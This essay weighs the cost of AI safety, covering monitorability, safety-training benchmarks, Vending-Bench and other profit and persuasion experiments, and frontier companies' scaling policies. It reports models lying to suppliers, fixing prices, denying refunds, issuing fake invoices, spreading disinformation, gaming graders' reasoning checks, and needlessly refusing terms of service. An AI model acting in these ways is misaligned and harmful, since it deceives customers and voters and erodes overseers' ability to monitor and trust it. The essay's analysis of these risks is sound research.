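Developers can also use more computing to keep a model's reasoning readable, so that people or other AI systems can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing to get the same result, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. If the larger model did a task for $1.00 and the smaller one for $1.20, the tax would be 20 percent, and a competitor with no interest in monitoring would use the larger model.

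Safety training can make written reasoning less informative. Sun and colleagues reward reasoning that assesses danger and agrees with the answer. A reward-seeking model might learn to write whatever reasoning the grader scores highly, which would make it harder to monitor what the model was really doing.

### The fair comparison

The same safety training can look like a large gain or a small loss, depending on the baseline. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained several versions of Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and measured both their general usefulness and how often various attacks produced harmful answers:

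| Version | Usefulness score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 17.8 | 41.3% |
| Ordinary instruction training | 45.3 | 39.7% |
| Instruction and safety training | 43.8 | 26.0% |
| Instruction training with written reasoning | 44.4 | 28.5% |
| Instruction and safety training with written reasoning | 44.1 | 7.6% |

The version with ordinary safety training scored 26 points higher than the pretrained model but 1.5 points lower than the version that had only instruction training. The second comparison comes closer to measuring the alignment tax. With examples of written reasoning, in which the model explained why a request was harmful before refusing it, the loss was only 0.3 points and harmful answers fell further.

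The experiments on reasoning models start from a fairly good baseline. Before its new safety training, s1.1-32B was already useful and answered most harmful questions. It was not quite a helpful-only model, because Qwen, its base model, had received some safety training and part of its effect remained.

A developer that skipped safety work would use the time and computing it saved to make its model more capable. This matters for Sun and colleagues' results because their models practised mathematics and coding during safety training. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by half a point, but the same practice without any safety training might have raised it by 2 points. The alignment tax would then be 1.5 points, even though the score rose. A fair test would give both versions the same amount of training and use all of the unsafe version's training to improve its capabilities.

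Large AI companies could do this comparison best, since they can make helpful-only versions of their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If they published test scores for both these versions and the models they release, outsiders could see how much safety training reduces capability at full scale.

### Refusals and test scores as substitutes

Most of these measurements come from small open models, and most of the safety training was much cruder than a large company's. Huang and colleagues did all of their safety training at the end, in minutes, without including reasoning problems to preserve the model's earlier skills. When Latif and colleagues compared nine models, the three large commercial ones gave unsafe answers to between 2.5 and 5.5 percent of harmful prompts, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters did so more than half the time. The 31-point loss therefore shows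 the risk of one training method, but is a poor estimate of what commercial models have lost. DeepSeek-R1, a model of more realistic size, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, but this is only one model and one test.

Refusal is also an unreliable sign of safety. One of the questions classed as harmful in the experiment by Huang and colleagues asks for "the f word" in Spanish, which is rude but not dangerous. The same model can get different results on different tests. After training on R1-ACT, the model that Xie and colleagues studied responded safely to 98.4 percent of prompts on three tests but gave harmful answers to 40 percent of the questions in a fourth. Rewording requests can change the results even more. Latif and colleagues found that one small model complied with 13.1 percent of harmful requests as first written, but with 91.5 percent when they were rewritten in the most effective of 20 other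 styles.

Teaching a model to refuse may do little harm to its other abilities because refusing takes so little reasoning. Hu and colleagues switched off the parts of two 7-billion-parameter models that seemed most important for reasoning. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could then barely tell true answers from false ones, but they could still separate safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This suggests that refusing and reasoning depend on largely separate parts of these models, which would help explain why some safety training barely reduces capability. Hu and colleagues saw this separation as a weakness, because a model that reacts to familiar signs of danger is easy to fool with an unfamiliar request. Safe behavior that required a model to understand the consequences of its actions might overlap much more with its other abilities and be harder to add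 without weakening them.

None of these tests measures whether a model would leave people in control of money or power that it gained for them. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still deceive its owner during a long project. Preventing such deception could reduce a model's capabilities much more than teaching refusals does, or less if the same training also made the model more reliable.

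Test scores are also an imperfect measure of effectiveness in the world. Exams consist of separate questions, but an AI agent may have to complete many steps in a row. Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if the agent wrongly refuses any of them. An agent that refuses 0.1 percent of harmless steps finishes 95 percent of its jobs, while one that refuses 1 percent finishes only about 61 percent, even though both could have the same score in mathematics. If the agent can ask its owner for permission and carry on, the same refusals might delay the job by only a few minutes.

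## Experiments that reward AI for sales, profit and votes

Christiano judges a system by how well it gains money and influence, which exam scores don't measure. A few experiments come closer by rewarding AI systems for sales, profit or changed minds, and they also record whether the systems cheat. An early one, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, used text adventure games in which agents earned points for reaching goals while researchers counted their lies and other harms. The researchers found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but agents they steered towards less harmful choices could still play competently.

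An honest AI can lose such a contest because it refuses to cheat, or because safety training has made it worse at legitimate work such as negotiating. Christiano's test counts both handicaps, because an unsafe rival would be free to cheat. Every lawful competitor shares the first handicap, and governments can reduce it by catching cheats. The loss of ability puts an honest AI behind lawful competitors too, and only better alignment methods can reverse it.

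### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played each audience of 20 invented people. Each member read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose between the messages.

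El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event. It then trains on the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning behind it. With text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

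To measure misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Misconduct | Messages flagged before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
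| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 23 to 25 percent for Llama and from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2 percent. El and Zou call this pattern, in which a model becomes more competitive and less aligned, "Moloch's Bargain".

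The paper's summary gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic. For example, it reports the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in Qwen's posts as 188.6 percent more disinformation. It also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama the 6.3-point gain with about 6 percent more misrepresentation, while text feedback gave it 5.9 points with 14 percent more. "Sales" here means choices between two pitches, and the audience had no option not to buy.

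False claims can explain only part of the gains in sales and social media. GPT-4o flagged false claims in 2.6 percent of the trained Llama's sales pitches. Even if every one of those pitches won only because of its false claim, Llama would still have won 53.3 percent of its contests honestly. The same calculation gives 52.7 percent for Qwen's social media posts. In the elections, the share of messages containing disinformation was larger than the models' gain in votes, so false claims could in principle account for the whole gain.

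In two cases, misconduct and success did not rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products about 57 percent more often than before but won almost exactly half its contests, so the extra deception gave it no advantage. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. A seller that trained its model to please customers and also penalised false claims might therefore keep most of the benefit. El and Zou left that experiment to future work, so their results don't show how much an honest model would lose. They do show that telling a model to be truthful is weak protection once training rewards something else. Other models similarly learned to satisfy their graders.

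GPT-4o's judgements were fairly reliable in a small sample. People labelled 100 of the messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. Agreement was lowest, at 16 out of 20, on whether a post encouraged unsafe behaviour. What should count as misalignment is more debatable. El and Zou include populism because it oversimplifies problems and sets people against each other. But populist campaigning is legal and many human politicians do it, so a model that avoided it would be at a disadvantage against rivals who stay within the law.

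The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with invented people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a short biography. The trained models won at least as often on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18 and 19 percent, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

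Simulated customers read the sales pitch but never receive the product. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer who received hard plastic could return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, since US law prohibits deceptive sales practices. El and Zou also tested Llama's pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is very close to the simulated result, but these people didn't receive the products either.

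Simulated audiences may become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them, because the real customer would then also be a model reading a description. Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job, though they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### A year of running a vending machine

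Running a business, unlike making a one-message sales pitch, involves dealing with the same suppliers and customers for months. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates this in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates by email. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes hostile suppliers. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so a model that lies is to some extent following instructions.

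Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026. The conduct in the table comes from the solo and competitive runs together, and part of the description of Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
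| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refunds, fixed prices with rivals |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

Astra made the most money and is the only model in the table that Andon Labs did not catch lying. Running it for a simulated year costs $810, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After subtracting that cost and the starting $500, Astra is still ahead, with about $14,200 to Sol's $13,800, though Andon Labs gives a margin of about $1,100 either way on Astra's balance. Honesty doesn't prevent a model from winning this test. But models from different companies differ in ability as well as conduct, and an equally able model that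 was willing to lie might have earned more than Astra.

Successive models from one company make a somewhat better comparison. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned about $1,900 less, but those balances come from runs without competitors, so refusing to collude can't explain the difference. The difference may also be chance, because it is smaller than the margin of about $2,100 on Opus 5's balance.

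Stronger evidence that alignment reduces performance came in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", found that Opus 4.8 had given up the deception of earlier Claude models and joined cartels less often, but also made less money. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, for example when hidden instructions tried to hijack it. A model that is easier to fool will do worse against hostile suppliers however honest it is, so some of the lower profit may reflect reduced robustness. Because both changes appeared in the same model, the results can't separate their effects.

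Some of the misconduct returned in a later Claude model. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In the competitive vending test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Misconduct doesn't guarantee a win in that test. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics and beat Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in the result.

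Individual lies did save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and failed to get its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, saving it 26 percent per can. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 won a 40 percent price cut by falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier. The same model counted hundreds of dollars in refused refunds among its successes. Futurism put its average final balance at just over $8,000, so $400 of refunds, for example, would have been about 5 percent of it.

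Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. The company's posts mostly describe examples and do not relate profit to the number of lies in each run. The most useful experiment would run one model many times, with an enforced ban on lying and collusion in half the runs. Because the model's abilities would be the same in both halves, the difference in profit would be the cost of the ban.

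### Real money

Tests with real money have not yet produced any profit to compare. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, the models sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in invoices for work they hadn't done, and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so the test doesn't show whether any recipients would have paid. It does show that crude cheating can quickly meet resistance. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending so many messages, so it turned to invoices, and one recipient of Grok 4.5's spam complained publicly.

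Andon Labs set stricter rules in a similar test at the end of November 2026. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) explains that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The models could not contact strangers and had to make refunds easy. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all fifteen businesses lost money, and they made twelve sales between them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

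Astra also refused to accept some websites' terms of service, according to Faisal. No law requires a business to refuse them, and a human competitor would have clicked "accept". This caution is closer to a loss of ability than to a ban on cheating. Every business in the test failed, so the caution may have saved Astra money, but it would be a serious handicap in a market where some businesses succeed.

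### Winning arguments

Political influence depends on persuasion, and AI already persuades better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) paired thousands of British participants with either an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation about a policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with AI moved them 13.9 points further towards the persuader's side than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9.

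The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same change of opinion. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. In a single conversation, an honest AI is therefore as persuasive as a dishonest one, as long as it has enough true things to say.

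A dishonest AI does better only if false claims are easier to find than true ones. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, an AI that had to drop a fifth of its claims and couldn't replace them would lose about 0.8 points out of 13.9. This estimate is rough, since the restricted AI also wrote more slowly and briefly, but it suggests that the loss on a typical policy question is small. The loss would be larger where the facts favour the other side. A 2025 study in *Science*, also led by Hackenburg, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate.

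The AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, a strategy any honest fundraiser could use.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who answered. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A campaign that wanted lasting influence would have to keep people talking to the AI.

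### Hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some voters used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of that group then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

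The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Counted as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign's effect was roughly 1 percentage point, which is small enough to be chance, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

The chatbot in the hidden campaign had few openings to bring up basic income. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Its arguments had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

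Openness did not cause the whole difference. The researchers paid people to have the open conversation and measured their opinions minutes later. Outside an experiment, most people would not choose to let a chatbot try to change their mind about economic policy, and those it persuaded might soon return to their old views. An honest company would therefore have far fewer chances to use this method, even though it is more effective.

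Users of the persuasive version were more likely to find the chatbot biased, and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is weak evidence that customers would leave, because the differences were about 0.1 points on a five-point scale and these users did not send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could get larger effects only by raising politics more often or arguing harder, both of which are easier to notice. Outsiders could also detect a campaign by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

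Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if the chatbot had enough users. A developer that refused to manipulate people would give up that influence and would not regain it by building a more capable model. This disadvantage comes from the ban on cheating, and outside audits are a more promising remedy than alignment research.

### Reputation, courts and detection

The tests leave out much of what a cheater can lose. A vending machine owner who refuses a $3 refund saves $3 that day, but loses $52 over the next year if the customer brought in $1 of profit a week and never returns. Vending-Bench counts only the balance at the end of one year, so later losses don't affect the score. The supplier that gave Opus 4.6 a 40 percent discount for its loyalty received only one more order. A real wholesaler would probably notice, and might warn others.

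Legal penalties also have to be large enough to cancel the gain from lying. If lying earns a business $400 a year and it has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $8,000 for the expected penalty to match the gain. Price-fixing can bring heavy penalties in real markets, but a model in a simulation faces none. Longer tests with lawsuits, reviews and customers who remember being deceived would probably make honest models look better than they do now.

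Reputation protects victims less when they meet the cheat only once, when the cheat can return under another name, or when nobody can tell that a claim was false. Participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. More capable AI may also be better at choosing lies it can get away with. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers, and the second most profitable model in the test.

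Christiano is most concerned about an AI that wants to keep power for itself, which is a different danger from petty fraud. Such an AI could have good commercial reasons to deal honestly for years, until it controlled enough that its reputation no longer mattered to it. Honesty might not reduce its profits during that time, and a business test would then give it the same score as a safe system.

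## What companies and governments have accepted in practice

Unlike the simulated vending machines, AI companies deal with real customers, courts and competitors, but their commercial results are still weak evidence of how much they give up for safety. A company's safety work changes along with its staff, money and timing, and nobody can see how the company would have done without that work. Companies' decisions are more informative, because a company that delays a model or refuses a contract gives up something outsiders can roughly measure.

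### Growth at a company known for caution

Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer and has also grown very fast. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that lenders can exchange for shares).

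These figures make it hard to believe that a reputation for caution drives customers away, but they don't show that customers pay for safety. Many may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, and an equally capable company without Anthropic's safeguards might have grown faster. The size of the alignment tax is also hard to infer from the losses. If safety work and safeguards took 3 percent of revenue, they would cost about $510 million a quarter, nearly as much as the operating loss, and nobody could identify that spending from the totals.

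In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says caution can help it recruit, since many people join because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks these recruits to explain their reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the overall strategy a "Race to the Top".

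Christiano had expected researchers' preferences to give safe projects this kind of help. If that help is large, a company can lose performance on each model through safety training and still end up with better models, because it hires better people. Amodei wants rivals to copy the practice, which would shrink the advantage. But he has an interest in this account, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out a weakness in the evidence in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noting that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values.

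Anthropic's caution is also only relative. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. If the critics are right, Anthropic's growth shows how well a company can do commercially at a level of safety that is still too low.

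### American buyers of Chinese models

Other buyers have chosen cheaper models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because these were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

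The report suggests that security worries don't outweigh a low price for these buyers, but it doesn't show that they would reject a safer model if everything else were equal. A company that sorts customer complaints may see little danger in any model, and it can add its own filters. Safety work is also unlikely to explain a large price difference. Anthropic's newer filters add about 1 percent to the computing a model needs, so removing them would hardly help Anthropic compete with a company that charged a fifth as much.

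Much of the danger also falls on people who aren't party to the sale. If someone uses a model to design a weapon, the company that chose the model for its low price is unlikely to be among the victims. Customer demand can therefore reward a model that protects customers' data or doesn't delete their files, but it gives developers much less reason to prevent catastrophes.

### A refused military customer

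Christiano's comparison includes political influence as well as money, and Anthropic lost some political influence by refusing a powerful customer. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic refused, the government, which could simply have bought from another company, labelled Anthropic a risk to the national-security supply chain. It also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with it.

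Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with different results:

- On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked them. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the military may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it may not punish the company more widely for refusing. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin called the label "unlawful retaliation".
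- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way in a separate and narrower case. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

In mid-October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Together, the two rulings seem to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but not drive away Anthropic's other customers.

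The direct loss of income was probably small. In July 2025, the department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic took in about that much every day in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on unrelated business could have cost it far more. If a tenth of its revenue had come from companies that also worked for the military, the ban would have put $1.7 billion a quarter at risk.

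A better alignment method would not have removed this cost, just as it would not remove the cost of refusing to lie in a negotiation. The dispute can also influence other companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing their disputes with the department. A rival that saw what happened to Anthropic might quietly accept terms it would otherwise have refused.

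### From a promise to pause to a promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic has changed its rules to limit how far it might have to fall behind competitors. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked safeguards to levels of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. This is some of the best evidence that one company's safety policy can influence other companies and governments.

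The promise became more flexible over time. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, the company decided that its next security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend much on such thefts. That may be right, but a company that sets its own standard can lower it when meeting it becomes inconvenient.

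The main change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely when Anthropic gave up the stricter promise.

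Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason to *Time*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitments were binding.

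Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay in some cases involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
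| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Close competitors with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row is implicit in the policy. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a lead it could give up or when its rivals are also making sacrifices for safety, but it makes no such promise in a close race with careless rivals. It could still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so. The first two commitments also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it often won't have that evidence.

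The question is no longer remote, because Anthropic announced several weeks before the end of November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first row of the table probably doesn't apply.

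When Anthropic goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly because others are doing the same, it has to publish what it calls a marginal risk analysis, in which it compares its models with competitors' and argues that its own add relatively little danger. If the analysis is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the board, must approve the report.

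The argument is reasonable for some dangers and poor for others. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, another model with that ability may add little risk. But if the danger is that Anthropic's own AI escapes control, the presence of careless rivals doesn't much reduce the risk Anthropic adds. If the rivals' systems have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 1 percent chance, Anthropic raises the total risk from 5 to 5.95 percent. That increase of 0.95 percentage points is almost as large as the 1 point it would add with no rivals.

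OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was rated medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The 2025 version added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

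The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the most careless company, but it lets the most careless company set the standard. If that company would stop 20 percent of dangerous requests, another that stopped 25 percent would satisfy the condition, even if it had previously stopped 95 percent. Most of the protection would have to come from the condition about overall risk. As with a fixed ceiling on risk, the rule is much stronger if someone outside the company decides whether it has been met.

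### Paying for safety with time

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter asking the government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter soon had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. However, signing or praising a letter takes little sacrifice, and this one asked for tools that could slow AI down later.

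Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and made the idea more specific on 30 November. He was worried about AI that builds its own successors without human understanding. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. He also wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous models.

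Anthropic took some of these steps alone. It postponed the pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. It will also try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei wants a wait four to six times as long for everyone, and the difference roughly indicates how much less delay a company will accept alone than under a common rule.

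Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, Nolan reports, so investors did not seem to mind. But one morning's trading is poor evidence about the cost of delay. Investors may have expected a law that would slow competitors too, or taken the warning as a sign that Anthropic's unreleased models were very powerful.

### How far behind a delay would leave a company

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days) on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, a delay of d days corresponds to a factor of 2^(d/110) in task length, which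 is about 1.5 for 60 days and 1.8 for 90 days.

The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. The table shows where a company would stand if it trailed a competitor at that level by a given time. The last column gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much each measure would slow the arrival of very advanced AI (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

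| Measure | Growth in task length over that time | Task length of a company that far behind | Estimated delay to very advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | 1.09 times | 24.7 hours | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Pre-training six weeks later, once | 1.30 times | 20.7 hours | 2 to 3 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | 1.46 times | 18.5 hours | 2 to 5 months |
| 90-day wait for each model | 1.77 times | 15.3 hours | 2 to 5 months |

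Lifland treated 60 to 90 days as one proposal. The shorter delays in each range are for AI that can fully automate AI research, and are about two months under the longer wait. The longer delays are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and are three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges.

The third column overstates what a waiting company would lose. During the wait it can still sell the new model, and its researchers can still use the previous one. Only a company that fell 60 or 90 days behind on every model would have a task length of 18.5 or 15.3 hours. METR's measure also leaves out customers, contracts and political influence, so a factor of 1.5 in task length doesn't mean a factor of 1.5 in efficiency as Christiano defines it.

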